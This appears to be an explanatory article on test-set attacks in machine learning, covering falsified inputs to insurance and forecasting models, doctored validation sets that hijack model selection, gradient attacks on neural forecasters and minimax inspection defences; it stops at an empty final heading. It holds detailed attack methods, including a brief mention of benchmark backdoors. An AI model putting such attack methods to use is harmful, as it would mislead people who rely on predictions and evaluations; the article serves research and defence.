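# Test-set attacks in machine learning and the defence actions against them

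## What is a test-set attack?

A test-set attack is the deliberate alteration of data that a machine-learning model receives after training. An attacker can change a single prediction by falsifying an input, such as an answer on an insurance form, or change a model's score by falsifying the examples used to evaluate it, which may affect the decision about which model to use. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the branch of computer security concerned with attacks on learned models, use the phrase in more than one way because the word "test" is ambiguous.

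### Training, validation and test data

A supervised model learns from examples labelled with the right answer, such as photographs with the name of the object or past customers with the cost of their claims. These examples are the training set. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers come close to the labels. A low error on the training set is weak evidence that the model will do well on new cases, because a model can memorise the examples. Developers want to know the true error, which is the average error on new cases from the same source. They cannot compute it without having every case, so they estimate it on examples that they kept out of training.

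They usually keep out two sets. A developer trains several candidates that differ in settings which training itself does not adjust, such as the number of layers in a neural network. The validation set decides between them. Petrucci, Pajola and colleagues (2025), in *Moshi Moshi?*, write the rule as

h* = argmin over c of L(h_c, S_val)

where h_c is the candidate trained with settings c, S_val is the validation set and L is the average error on it. Choosing a model in this way is model selection. The winner's validation score tends to flatter it, because the developer picked it for that very score. A third set, the test set, therefore supplies an independent figure for the chosen model.

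Article 3 of the EU AI Act has similar definitions. "Validation data" are used to evaluate a trained system and tune its settings, and "testing data" are used to confirm its expected performance before it goes on the market. The Act defines "input data" separately, as whatever the system receives in use and bases its output on. The terms are looser in machine-learning papers, where "test time" often means any time after training and "test instance" means any input, even when nobody is evaluating the system.

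A held-out score is trustworthy when the test items are random draws from the cases that the model will meet, because lucky and unlucky items then roughly cancel out. For a model that is right 90% of the time, a test of 1,000 random items gives a score with a standard error of about one percentage point. This calculation doesn't apply to items that an attacker has chosen or changed, however many there are, because they are no longer random draws.

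Tao, Feng and colleagues show how wrong a score can be after a test-set attack in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2022). They trained an image classifier on small pictures of ten kinds of object after scrambling the labels, so that it learned nothing useful. It scored 9.8% on unaltered test pictures, no better than guessing. They then changed the pixel values of the test pictures by at most 8 on a scale of 255, in whatever direction brought the classifier closer to the correct label, and it scored 100%. The test labels were correct, so checking them would not have revealed the attack.

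### Three meanings of the phrase

In the older of the two meanings relevant here, a test-set attack is one in which an attacker falsifies a model's inputs. *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2017) considers an attacker who does this to a predictor running a fixed model that anyone can inspect. In one example, an insurance company estimates what an applicant will cost and sets her premium accordingly, and she lies about her age or credit history. The company's loss is the difference between its prediction and the one it would have made from the true facts. It never observes this loss because it never sees the true facts. The paper is mainly about what the company can do in advance, such as checking one of the answers with a third party.

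Since 2025 several groups have studied altered evaluation data, mostly under other names. Suppose a client hires an online service to train a model and supplies both the training data and the validation set, but somebody has doctored the validation set. The service trains sound candidates on sound data, compares them by the usual rule and delivers the wrong one. Petrucci and colleagues call this "model selection hijacking", and their attacker can steer the choice towards a model that is less accurate, runs more slowly or uses more electricity. They also describe the reverse case, in which a dishonest provider gives the client a doctored validation set and profits from the client's larger computing bills. Pajola, Petrucci and colleagues (2026), in *Model Selection Hijacking Adversarial Attack*, add that public platforms such as Kaggle and Hugging Face distribute datasets with the split already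 made, and that hundreds of projects reuse the same split, so one doctored file could mislead all of them.

Petrucci and colleagues describe their attack as the first on model selection. That is probably right if selection means choosing among several candidate models, but Tao and colleagues had already shown how to corrupt an evaluation so that a single bad model passes its final check.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) used the name "test set attack" for a different attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary pictures, unchanged, and hopes that the classifier gets one wrong. They were criticising a large literature on defending image classifiers against tiny changes to pictures. In more than fifty papers they found much the same rules. The attacker receives a random picture x with label y, may add a change δ whose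 size ‖δ‖ is below a limit ε, and tries to make the classifier's loss on x + δ as large as possible. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that real attackers would follow such rules, and proposed the test set attack as a litmus test.

If a classifier errs on a fraction e of ordinary inputs, an attacker who submits k independent ones finds at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − e)^k. At an error rate of 5%, fourteen tries give better than even odds, and at 10%, seven are enough. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed raised the error rate on ordinary pictures, so they made this crude attack easier while making the sophisticated one harder. Gilmer and colleagues give the real example of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that judges whether a photograph contains a hot dog. Users with presumably no expertise in machine learning posted pictures that fooled it, including ones of a granola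 bar and a traffic cone.

One of the paper's own authors, Ian Goodfellow, dissented in a separate subsection. In his view the overall volume of errors is seldom what counts in security. An attacker cares whether errors are easy to find, whether they can be repeated at will and whether the same input fools many models, and a rare but predictable error may be worth more than a common and scattered one. He proposed weighing the two kinds of error by how often an attacker is actually present. If that share is p, a model's expected error is

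(1 − p) × (error on ordinary inputs) + p × (error under attack).

In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model beat an undefended one only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Goodfellow's point seems stronger wherever the attacker cannot choose among different inputs. The insurance applicant has only one life history, and the company's errors on other people's histories don't help her, so she has to change her own answers. Gilmer and colleagues' attack fits the content troll far better than the applicant, because the troll wants to get any forbidden picture past a filter.

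From here on, "test-set attack" means falsifying inputs or altering evaluation data. When an attacker alters nothing, the remedy is a more accurate model, since there is no tampering to prevent.

| Meaning | What the attacker alters | Who relies on it | What suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified inputs | Facts fed to a fixed model, such as an applicant's age | The predictor, such as an insurer | A prediction and the decision that rests on it |
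| Altered evaluation data | Validation sets, test sets, benchmark items | Anyone who chooses or approves a model by its score | The score, or the choice of model |
| Ordinary errors (Gilmer and colleagues) | Nothing | The predictor | A prediction |

### What an attacker wants and can do

A threat model is an explicit account of the attacker's goal, knowledge and powers. For falsified inputs, Alfeld and colleagues put most of it into one line. The attacker picks the falsification α that solves

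minimise ‖f(x + α) − t‖ + g(α), with α in A.

Here x is the true input, f is the predictor's model and t is the target, the prediction the attacker wants. The first term measures how far the prediction is from the target. The function g measures the effort, meaning the money, trouble or risk that the falsification involves. The feasible set A contains every alteration the attacker can make.

For example, suppose an insurer predicts yearly claims at 40 dollars per year of age plus 300 dollars per past accident. The prediction for a 50-year-old applicant with two accidents is 2,600 dollars, but she wants it to be 2,000. Her feasible set is the lies she can get away with, which are taking up to five years off her age and concealing one accident. If she did both in full, the prediction would fall to 2,100 dollars. But suppose each false year costs her 50 dollars' worth of trouble, and concealing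 the accident also costs 50. Each false year lowers the prediction by only 40 dollars, so she gives her true age, conceals the accident and settles for 2,300 dollars.

This is an attractive attack, which pulls the prediction towards a target. A repulsive attack has no target and pushes the prediction as far as possible from its original value, maximising ‖f(x + α) − f(x)‖ over the feasible set and ignoring effort. Here the repulsive attack uses both lies and moves the prediction by 500 dollars. Our applicant would not bother to go that far, but the insurer does not know her target or how much effort lying takes her. It may know roughly how much applicants can lie without being caught, and this is enough to work out that no applicant within those limits can shift the prediction by more than 500 dollars. This maximum is the worst-case loss, and the 2017 paper bases its defence on it. The terms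 "attractive" and "repulsive" go back to *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016). For classifiers, Gilmer and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a targeted attack, which needs one specific error (a cat labelled as a dog), and an untargeted one, for which any error will do.

The feasible set is the part that researchers most easily get wrong. Gilmer and colleagues arrange the possibilities from tight to loose:

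- changes to a given item that no human could detect;
- any change that preserves the item's content;
- any input that would not look suspicious;
- any input that carries a required payload, such as working malware;
- any input whatever.

Someone who pirates a boxing match can visibly alter the video, for example by cropping it, because viewers will put up with that. Gilmer and colleagues could find no convincing real case in which an attacker had to make undetectable changes, which is the tightest rule and the closest to the one most defence papers use. The choice of rule affects how strong a defence appears. The best defence of the time for recognising handwritten digits had withstood many attacks under the rule it was built for, which limited how much any single pixel could change. Other researchers had already beaten it with changes that were small by a different measure. When Gilmer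 and colleagues drew a line at a random angle across the digit, which any human would notice and ignore, they needed a median of six tries to find an error.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls between the two. Not all papers follow these definitions. The attacker that Petrucci and colleagues call "black-box" lacks the trained models but has the training data and knows the architectures of all the candidate models, which makes it a gray-box attacker under the taxonomy. Alfeld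 and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who sees the model, the true input and even the defence before choosing what to falsify. They make this assumption so that the defence does not depend on secrecy.

The same vocabulary applies to altered evaluation data. In the attack by Petrucci and colleagues, the goal is a "hijack metric", a property such as slowness that the attacker wants the winning model to have. The feasible set allows the attacker to rewrite some or all of the validation set, but not to change the training data, the code or the selection rule.

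### Evasion, poisoning and contamination

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive models largely by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself. Evasion happens after deployment, when the attacker modifies an input so that the trained model misjudges it. Falsified inputs are a form of evasion, but research on evasion has focused on classifiers and on changes too small to see. An applicant's false age may be off by years, and the model's output is a sum of money rather than a class.

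An attack's name does not reliably show whether it targets training or test data. The 2016 paper by Alfeld and colleagues has "data poisoning" in its title, but its attack is evasion under the 2025 taxonomy, because the forecaster uses a fixed model and the attacker falsifies only the recent values fed into it. "Poisoning" without qualification now usually means training-set poisoning.

Altered evaluation data do not fit easily into this scheme. The taxonomy mentions validation and testing as steps that usually come before deployment, but the attacks it describes fall into the training stage or the deployment stage. Even its term "testing data control" refers to tampering with inputs to a deployed model. Pajola and colleagues likewise criticise the research as a whole for looking almost exclusively at training and use. A security review that checks the training data and then monitors live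 inputs could therefore pass a system whose validation set someone had rewritten. The delivered model would show no trace of the tampering because it had been trained normally on clean data.

Contamination also produces a wrong score, but it leaves the test itself intact. Test items get into the training data, by accident or because a developer wants a higher ranking, and the model does well on questions it has already seen. Fresh questions fix contamination, but they don't help against a test-set attack if the attacker can rewrite them too.

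An attacker who alters only test data can still cause harm through training. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who plant corrupted items in a public benchmark, a shared test that developers use to compare their models, and count on some developers to train on it. Training on the benchmark raises a model's score but also gives the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular feature of the input. A developer who used the benchmark only for evaluation would avoid the backdoor.

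## How does an attacker choose the best false inputs?

When a model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, an attacker can calculate the best false inputs exactly. Alfeld and colleagues showed how in a 2016 paper on forecasting, where a model predicts future values of a quantity, such as a price or a website's daily visits, from its recent values. Their attacker profits if the forecast is wrong in a particular way, and she can misreport the recent values or actually push them up or down. She knows the model and sees all the recent values before she changes any, much like a company falsifying its accounts.

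### The forecasting model

An autoregressive model of order d predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of the last d values:

x_t = θ_1 x_{t−1} + θ_2 x_{t−2} + … + θ_d x_{t−d}

To forecast further ahead, the predictor uses recursive forecasting, which applies the same formula again with earlier forecasts in place of the values it doesn't have yet. The paper's running example is a model of order 2 with weights 0.5 and −0.6, which uses Monday's and Tuesday's values to forecast the next three days. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, Wednesday's forecast is 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4, Thursday's is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 2 = −1, and Friday's is 0.5 × (−1) − 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.74.

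Recursion spreads a falsehood. A false value for Tuesday enters the forecasts for Wednesday and Thursday directly, and through them it reaches Friday's. Recursion also makes the model hard to keep secret. Somebody who sees the three forecasts, and knows that Tuesday's value was 2 and that the model has order 2, can write down two equations for the two weights:

−1 = 0.4 θ_1 + 2 θ_2

−0.74 = −1 θ_1 + 0.4 θ_2

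The only solution is 0.5 and −0.6. So the assumption that the attacker knows the model is less demanding here than it sounds.

Alfeld and colleagues write the recursion as repeated multiplication by one matrix. Let h be the number of days to forecast. The recent values go in a column of length h, oldest first, with zeros at the top if d, the number of past values the model uses, is less than h. Multiplying this column by the h × h one-step matrix S moves every value up one place, drops the top one and adds the next forecast at the bottom. The last row of S therefore holds h − d zeros followed by the weights in reverse order. In the example, the rows of S are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −0.6, 0.5). One multiplication turns (0, 1, 2) into (1, 2, 0.4), and two more give (0.4, −1, −0.74), which are the three forecasts.

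The attacker's changes form a shorter column δ, with one entry for each of the d values that the model uses. The padding matrix Z puts h − d zeros on top of δ, so that each change lines up with the value it alters. If x is the column of true values, the forecast after the attack is

t̂ = S^h (x + Zδ) = S^h x + S^h Z δ

The term S^h x is the forecast without the attack. The term S^h Z δ is the shift the attacker causes, and it does not depend on the true values. In the example, S^3 Z has two columns, one for the effect of adding 1 to Monday's value and one for the effect of adding 1 to Tuesday's.

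| Forecast for | Honest forecast | Effect of Monday +1 | Effect of Tuesday +1 | After Monday +1 and Tuesday −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 0.4 | −0.6 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| Thursday | −1 | −0.3 | −0.35 | −0.95 |
| Friday | −0.74 | +0.21 | −0.475 | −0.055 |

To raise Friday's forecast, an attacker should raise Monday's value and lower Tuesday's, a combination that is hard to guess from the weights alone. Changing each by 1 raises Friday's forecast by 0.685, to −0.055. It also lowers Wednesday's forecast by 1.1, and whether that matters depends on her target.

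### The attacker's problem

This is the attractive attack from the previous section, with a whole series t as the target and the feasible set written as a budget β:

minimise ‖t̂ − t‖ + effort(δ), subject to size(δ) ≤ β

Even an attacker who can enter any numbers she likes cannot reach some targets, because the predictor's model cannot produce them. In the example, Friday's forecast always equals 0.5 times Thursday's minus 0.6 times Wednesday's. If the attacker wants forecasts of 1, 10 and 10 for the three days, the first two would make Friday's 4.4. The closest she can get is about −1.1, 11.7 and 6.5. Alfeld and colleagues call the distance between these forecasts and her target the attacker's "disappointment".

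The problem becomes easy to solve if she measures her miss by squared errors. Let W be a matrix of weights for the days she cares about, so that W = diag(1, 1, 2) counts Friday's squared error double. Write r = S^h x − t for the miss before the attack, and M = S^h Z for the matrix of effects. The miss after the attack is r + Mδ, and its weighted square is

(r + Mδ)ᵀ W (r + Mδ) = δᵀMᵀWMδ + 2rᵀWMδ + rᵀWr

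The attacker cannot influence the last term, so she can drop it. Halving what remains gives the standard form

½ δᵀQδ + cᵀδ, with Q = MᵀWM and c = MᵀWr

The quantity δᵀQδ is a weighted sum of squares and is never negative, so the function is shaped like a bowl, or at worst like a trough with a flat floor. A search therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one. If the limits on δ are linear inequalities, the attacker's problem is a quadratic program, which ordinary software solves to the true optimum.

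### What holds the attacker back

Three cases in the paper show how real limits fit into this form.

In one example, the predictor forecasts visits to a website to place advertisements, and the attacker controls a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. She can add up to β false visits on any day but cannot remove real ones, so each change must lie between 0 and β.

A commodity trader has a different limit. She gains if the other party to a contract forecasts the price badly, and she can use a store of β units to inflate past figures such as apparent demand. She may divide the units among the days as she likes, but no change may be negative and the changes must not total more than β. These limits are also linear, so both attackers can use a quadratic program.

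The owner of a paper mill has no fixed limit. The predictor forecasts electricity use, which she can raise by turning on heaters or lower by making less paper, and either costs her money. Alfeld and colleagues approximate her cost as λδᵀHδ, where the matrix H describes how expensive each change is and the number λ sets how much cost matters to her compared with hitting the target. Without hard limits, she finds the minimum by setting the derivative to zero:

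δ = −(Q + 2λH)⁻¹ c

The 2 appears because the loss has been halved and the effort has not.

The one-week example shows how much these limits matter. Suppose the attacker wants Friday's forecast to be 0 instead of −0.74 and does not care about the other days. If there is almost no penalty for changing values, she reaches 0 by raising Monday's value by 0.58 and lowering Tuesday's by 1.30. With H as the identity matrix and λ = 0.135, she makes changes half as large, and the forecast rises only to −0.37. An attacker who can only increase values, like the botnet's owner, has to leave Tuesday's unchanged, because raising it would lower Friday's forecast. With a budget of 1, she raises Monday's value and can bring the forecast only to −0.53.

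### Is the calculation worth the trouble?

An attacker could choose false inputs without calculating the optimal attack. Alfeld and colleagues compared two simpler methods with the optimal attack. A greedy attacker finds the best change to the latest value, keeps it, then does the same for each earlier value in turn. A random attacker tries 100 falsifications and uses the best one.

The tests on artificial data used models of order 5 and forecasts seven steps ahead. The attacker could move each of the five inputs by up to one third in either direction. All the models were weakly stationary, which means that the average and spread of the series they describe do not drift over time. With four models and 1,000 random targets for each, the greedy attack tended to do better than the random one on one model and worse on another, and the gain from the optimal attack was not clearly large. The differences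 were clearer with 1,000 different models and one target each. The optimal attack did much better than the other two, and the greedy attack did slightly better than the random one. The optimal attack can't do worse than the others, so the comparison only shows the size of its lead, which seems to vary a lot from model to model. The comparison leaves out the worst 5% of results because a few attacks missed their targets by very wide margins.

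In a realistic example, Alfeld and colleagues fitted a model of order 5 to US natural gas prices from 2014 and attacked a single ten-day forecast. One attacker wanted the forecast to show two spikes, 0.15 above the average price, on the fifth and tenth days. The other wanted two dips of the same size. Each could add at most 0.1 in total to the five past prices and could not lower any of them. The upward attacker got both spikes, and her forecast came very close to the best that the model allowed. The downward attacker got only the second dip. The model would have allowed the first dip too, so the limits on her changes must have prevented it, perhaps the ban on lowering prices in particular. Both attackers were meant to give ten times as much weight to the two target days as to the others, but the printed formula gives the extra weight to days 1 and 10, so the weighting actually used is uncertain.

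A last test varied the budget on the same gas data, with 1,000 different targets and with changes in both directions allowed. The greedy attack was close to optimal even on a large budget, and came closer as the budget shrank. The random attack also caught up, because 100 tries cover a small space better than a large one. An attacker's skill therefore matters less when the budget is small. A predictor who can shrink the budget, such as by inspections or penalties, gains some protection against both skilled and unskilled attackers, and the defences of 2017 build on this.

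### Attacks that unfold over time

The attacker in the 2016 paper by Alfeld and colleagues sees every input before she changes any. An attacker who fakes web traffic day by day, however, has to choose Monday's change before she knows Tuesday's true value. Alfeld and colleagues left this case for future work, but noted that such an attacker can never do better than one who sees all the inputs first.

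Chen and Zhu (2020), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, solved this by treating the attack as a control problem, like steering a vehicle along a path. At each step, their attacker adds an amount u_t to the quantity being forecast, not just to the record of it. The quantity then develops from its new value under its own dynamics and random noise. The predictor observes the result correctly and makes new forecasts at every step. The attacker tries to minimise the sum of the squared differences between the forecasts and her targets, plus λu_t² for each intervention. She can set targets for every forecast of the next day's value, for all the forecasts of one final day, or for every forecast the predictor makes.

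If the dynamics and the forecasting model are both linear and the attacker knows them, she can work backwards from the last step. She does nothing at that step, because no forecast she cares about comes later. For the step before, she can calculate the future loss from each possible situation and choose the change that minimises the sum of present and future losses. Repeating this back to the start gives her a rule for every step that turns the latest values into an intervention. Engineers call this method a linear quadratic regulator. Because each rule uses the values that actually occurred, it also corrects for random shocks.

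Chen and Zhu tested it on a series that swings around zero, with an attacker who wanted the forecasts to swing half as far. Over 50 runs, the attacker's average loss was 133.9 with no attack and 11.5 with the optimal one. A greedy attacker, who considered only the next forecast at each step, averaged 1,492, about eleven times the loss from doing nothing. Her changes stayed in the series and disturbed later values, which then needed even larger corrections. The greedy attacker of 2016, by contrast, judged each change by its effect on the whole forecast, so no change could leave her worse off.

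Looking ahead does not always help so much. One set of simulations used a published model of US economic growth. Because the model is nonlinear, the attacker can only approximate the best attack, so she plans several steps, carries out the first and then plans again. Her average loss, which she wants to keep low, was 6.87 without an attack, 3.23 with the greedy method and 3.03 with planning (all in ten-thousandths), so planning lowered it by only about 6% compared with the greedy method.

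The same paper drops the assumption that the attacker knows the system. She watches the values and the forecasts for the first 17 steps of a 50-step run, fits linear models to both, then begins her attack and keeps updating the models. The quantity she tries to minimise averaged 4.20 over 100 runs, against 1.43 for an attacker with full knowledge. In the run that Chen and Zhu plotted, the forecasts were erratic for about five steps after the attack began and then settled on her target, even though the real dynamics were nonlinear.

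### Attacks on neural networks

Many forecasters now use neural networks, for which no general formula gives the best attack. An attacker who knows the network can still compute the gradient, the rate at which the forecast error changes with each input. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, moves every input by a fixed small amount in the direction that raises the error. Stronger versions take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. They usually find a good attack, but it is not guaranteed to be the best.

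*Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to move a forecast towards a target. It minimises the distance between forecast and target together with the size of the change to the input, and adds a term that compares the series by their frequencies, to keep the false inputs from looking jagged. On weather data, the average distance between the target and the forecast of PatchTST, a widely used network, fell from 0.216 to 0.086. An ordinary gradient attack reached 0.125, and *Fre-CW* without the frequency term reached 0.093, so most of the improvement over the ordinary attack came from optimising the distance directly. On one set of hourly data, the distance fell less, from 0.420 to 0.340.

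The choice of target makes these figures hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues used the true future series, raised by 10%. A real attacker does not know the future, and a forecast close to that target may well be more accurate than the one the model would have made without the attack. They also attacked DLinear, a simple linear model, with similar success. For a linear model, the quadratic program of 2016 would give the exact optimum, which would have been a useful check on how far the gradient methods fall short of it.

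Choosing false values is also harder when the predictor makes a new forecast at every step, because successive inputs share readings. If each forecast uses the last 96 values, a single reading appears in 96 successive inputs. Most published attacks treat each input separately and may give the same reading a different false value each time. An attacker can't do that to a meter whose past readings are already on record. In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) required one false value per reading, within 10% of the true one, and found it by adding up the gradients from all the inputs in which the reading appears.

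Su and colleagues attacked four networks and raised their mean squared error by an average of 10.9% on data about electricity transformers, 25.7% on electricity consumption and 9.5% on road traffic. The best older methods, which they adapted by picking one of the conflicting false values at random, raised it by 6.4%, 8.4% and 3.1% respectively. These effects are moderate, given that the attacker may falsify every reading by up to 10%.

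Requiring the false inputs to be consistent made the attacks much weaker. On the traffic data, the fast gradient sign method raised one network's error by 85.9% without this requirement and by 3.8% with it. The new method, which meets the requirement, raised the error by 15.5%. The strongest inconsistent attack raised that network's error by 105%, but the same false inputs made three other networks slightly more accurate on average. Earlier reports of forecasts collapsing under tiny changes may therefore depend heavily on letting the attacker change past readings again at every step. Even the consistent attack assumes that the attacker knows the future, because it calculates the false value for one reading from inputs that end as many as 95 steps later and from the true values that follow them.

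*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who must act as the data arrive and has only limited recent history. She attacks fewer than 10% of the steps, choosing those where the network's prediction interval, the range it predicts for the next value, is unusually wide by recent standards. The error at the attacked steps was up to 2.17 times that of an attack that ignored the intervals on household electricity data, and up to 2.42 times on data from 25 homes in Texas. A standard detector also had more trouble telling the attacked inputs from clean ones.

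These ratios probably overstate what good timing achieves, because they compare one attack with another rather than with an unattacked forecast, and they count only the attacked steps. A wide interval means that the forecast is uncertain and likely to be wrong even without an attack, although Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe these as moments of high confidence. On the household data, tripling the size of the simplest attack raised the error at the selected steps only from 0.253 to 0.297, which suggests that much of the error was present before the attack. The advantage of good timing also shrank for larger changes to the input, falling from 2.17 times to 1.08 times with one of the iterative methods.

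More recent targets include foundation models, which learn from many kinds of time series and can forecast a new one without further training. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) tests attacks on six of them, varying the size and position of the changes, the length of the input and the size of the model. Attackers may not need gradients. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) describes an existing attack on forecasting systems built from language models, in which the attacker submits inputs and uses the resulting forecasts to work out which small changes do the most damage.

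## How does a predictor find its best defence action?

A predictor that cannot recognise false inputs can still prevent some of them. An insurer can check an applicant's accident record with a third party, and a forecaster can verify one day's price at its source. They usually can't check everything, so they need to know which check would most limit an attacker's ability to mislead them. Alfeld and colleagues showed how to choose it in a 2017 paper, for a predictor that knows what an attacker can do but not what she wants.

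### The order of play

The paper describes a game with four steps:

1. The predictor picks a defence action b from a list B, such as "verify Thursday's price", and publishes it together with its model f.
2. The attacker sees the model, the action and the true input x.
3. She picks a falsification α from A_b, the part of her feasible set that the action leaves open.
4. The predictor receives x + α and suffers a loss that depends on f(x + α) − f(x), the change in its prediction.

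Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. One side, the leader, commits to an action first, and the other side sees it before responding. Moving first does not disadvantage the predictor against an attacker who would learn the model and the defence anyway. *Adversarial Robustness of Similarity-Based Link Prediction* (2019) uses the same order of moves for an analyst who wants to predict links in a network. She first chooses which of her queries about the network to make reliable, and the attacker then chooses which links to hide.

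Like the insurer in the first section, the predictor knows the feasible set and how each action would narrow it, but not the attacker's target or how much effort a lie takes her. It also doesn't know how she measures her distance from the target, or what the true input is. If it knew the true input, it could undo the attack.

This game is not zero-sum. An insurance applicant, for example, wants a low premium and gains nothing from an error that raises it. We therefore cannot assume that she will do the predictor as much harm as possible, which makes the predictor's problem hard to formulate and, at first sight, impossible to solve.

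### From two levels to one

To judge an action b, the predictor has to consider every attacker who might turn up and work out what each would do. In symbols, it looks for the b in B that minimises

max over x, t, miss and effort of loss( f(x + α*) − f(x) )

where α* is the attacker's best attractive attack within A_b, the one that minimises miss( f(x + α) − t ) + effort(α).

Here "miss" is the attacker's measure of distance from her target t, and "loss" is the predictor's measure of harm. This is a bi-level problem, because one optimisation contains another. The inner optimisation is the attacker's, and the predictor would have to solve it for infinitely many combinations of target, distance measure and effort.

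Theorem 1 of the paper removes the inner level. It states that the predictor can choose the same action by solving

min over b in B of max over x and over α in A_b of loss( f(x + α) − f(x) )

This is an ordinary minimax problem, in which the predictor picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The problem no longer depends on the attacker's motives.

The proof fixes an action and a true input, then compares the greatest loss that any attacker would choose to cause with the greatest loss that any feasible falsification could cause. The first cannot exceed the second, because every attacker picks from the same feasible set. To show that the two are equal, Alfeld and colleagues construct an attacker they call a phantom. Her target is the most harmful prediction that any feasible falsification can produce, lying takes her no effort, and she measures distance as the predictor measures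 loss. She can reach her target exactly, so she does, and the predictor suffers the maximum loss. Several falsifications may produce that prediction, but the loss is the same whichever she uses, because it depends only on the prediction.

The proof requires only that the loss be zero when the prediction does not change and positive when it does. It applies to any model, including a classifier or a system that ranks search results.

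In the first section's insurance example, lies can move the prediction by up to 500 dollars if the insurer checks nothing. If it verifies ages, an applicant can still move the prediction by 300 dollars by concealing an accident. If it verifies accident records, an applicant can still move the prediction by 200 dollars by lying about their age by five years. The best action is therefore to verify accident records, and the insurer can work this out without knowing what any applicant wants.

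The predictor has to know the feasible set, which is a strong assumption. If applicants can in fact understate their age by ten years, false ages can move the prediction by 400 dollars, and verifying ages becomes the better action. Alfeld and colleagues see an advantage in stating the attacker's limits explicitly in the problem, because a predictor can then calculate how much it would gain by tightening them through law or technology.

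The worst-case loss is an upper limit on the harm, and real attackers may do far less. The applicant in the first section found that giving a false age was more trouble than it was worth, so she would do no harm once the insurer verified accident records. But if nearly all applicants lie about their age and hardly any conceal accidents, an insurer that follows the minimax rule is checking the wrong thing. A predictor with good evidence about its attackers might prefer to minimise its average loss over them. In the link-prediction game, which is Bayesian, the defender does this by weighing several possible attackers.

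### The worst attack on a linear predictor

Theorem 1 still leaves a maximum over all true inputs and all feasible falsifications. If the predictor is linear, so that f(x) = Mx for some matrix M, the true input drops out:

f(x + α) − f(x) = Mx + Mα − Mx = Mα

When a predictor is linear, a given falsification of its input has the same effect on the prediction whatever the true input is. Adding a constant, such as a fixed fee on every premium, doesn't change this effect because the constant cancels. The autoregressive forecasters of the previous section are linear in this sense, with M = S^h Z.

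Alfeld and colleagues then assume that the loss and the feasible set are both quadratic. The loss is a weighted sum of squares, (Mα)ᵀW(Mα), where W now contains the predictor's own weights for the different forecasts. The feasible set is an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) of all α with αᵀCα ≤ c². If C is the identity matrix, the squares of the attacker's changes can sum to at most c². A larger number on the diagonal of C makes the corresponding input harder to falsify.

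The matrices W and C are positive-definite, meaning that each assigns a positive size to every nonzero change. They can therefore be factored as W = VᵀV and C = GᵀG. The loss is then the squared length of VMα, and the attacker must keep the length of Gα at or below c.

The next step is to measure the falsification in units of the attacker's limit, by writing a = Gα/c. Then α = cG⁻¹a, and her problem becomes:

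maximise c² ‖VMG⁻¹a‖², subject to ‖a‖ ≤ 1

She may now pick any point in an ordinary ball of radius 1, and the matrix VMG⁻¹ turns her choice into damage.

A matrix stretches a ball into an ellipsoid (or flattens it into a lower-dimensional one). The singular values of the matrix are the lengths of this ellipsoid's semi-axes, measured from the centre to the surface. The largest one, σ₁, is therefore the farthest that the matrix can send any point of the ball. The lecture handout *What to know about matrix norms* recommends the same picture for the spectral norm, which is another name for σ₁. The point of the ball that travels farthest is the top right-singular vector, s₁. Theorem 2 follows directly:

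worst attack: α = c G⁻¹ s₁

worst-case loss: c² σ₁²

The opposite attack, −α, does equal damage. The worst-case loss grows with the square of the attacker's reach, c, so halving c cuts the loss by three quarters. The ranking of the actions doesn't depend on c as long as c is the same for all of them, so the predictor can choose well given only the relative difficulty of falsifying each input.

Standard software computes singular values quickly, and the predictor needs one such computation for each action on its list. For very large matrices, Alfeld and colleagues suggest the power method. It starts from almost any vector, repeatedly multiplies it by (VMG⁻¹)ᵀ(VMG⁻¹) and rescales it to length 1 each time. Each multiplication increases the vector's component along s₁ relative to its other components, so the vector turns towards s₁.

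The paper assumes that the list of actions is finite. A predictor that can vary an action continuously, for example by dividing a budget between checks of different strictness, would also have to search over the possible divisions. The paper leaves this for later work.

### How to represent an inspection

Suppose the predictor verifies input i, so that the attacker cannot falsify it. Representing this in C would require infinitely large entries, because lying about that input would have to be infinitely hard. But the formula for the worst attack uses only G⁻¹, where the predictor can represent infinite difficulty by setting row i and column i to zero. The zero row makes component i of α = cG⁻¹a zero whatever a the attacker chooses, and the zero column prevents component i of a from affecting the other inputs.

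This shortcut is exact when C and G are diagonal, as in all the experiments of the 2017 paper, where both are the identity matrix. It can give the wrong answer if lying about one input makes lying about another easier or harder. For example, suppose there are two inputs, C has 1s on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere, and c = 1. Once the predictor has verified the first input, the attacker can change the second by at most 1. But if the predictor uses the symmetric square root of C as G and sets the row and column of G⁻¹ to zero, the calculated limit is 1.19. It is safer to delete the row and column from C and compute G from the smaller matrix.

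### Wednesday or Thursday?

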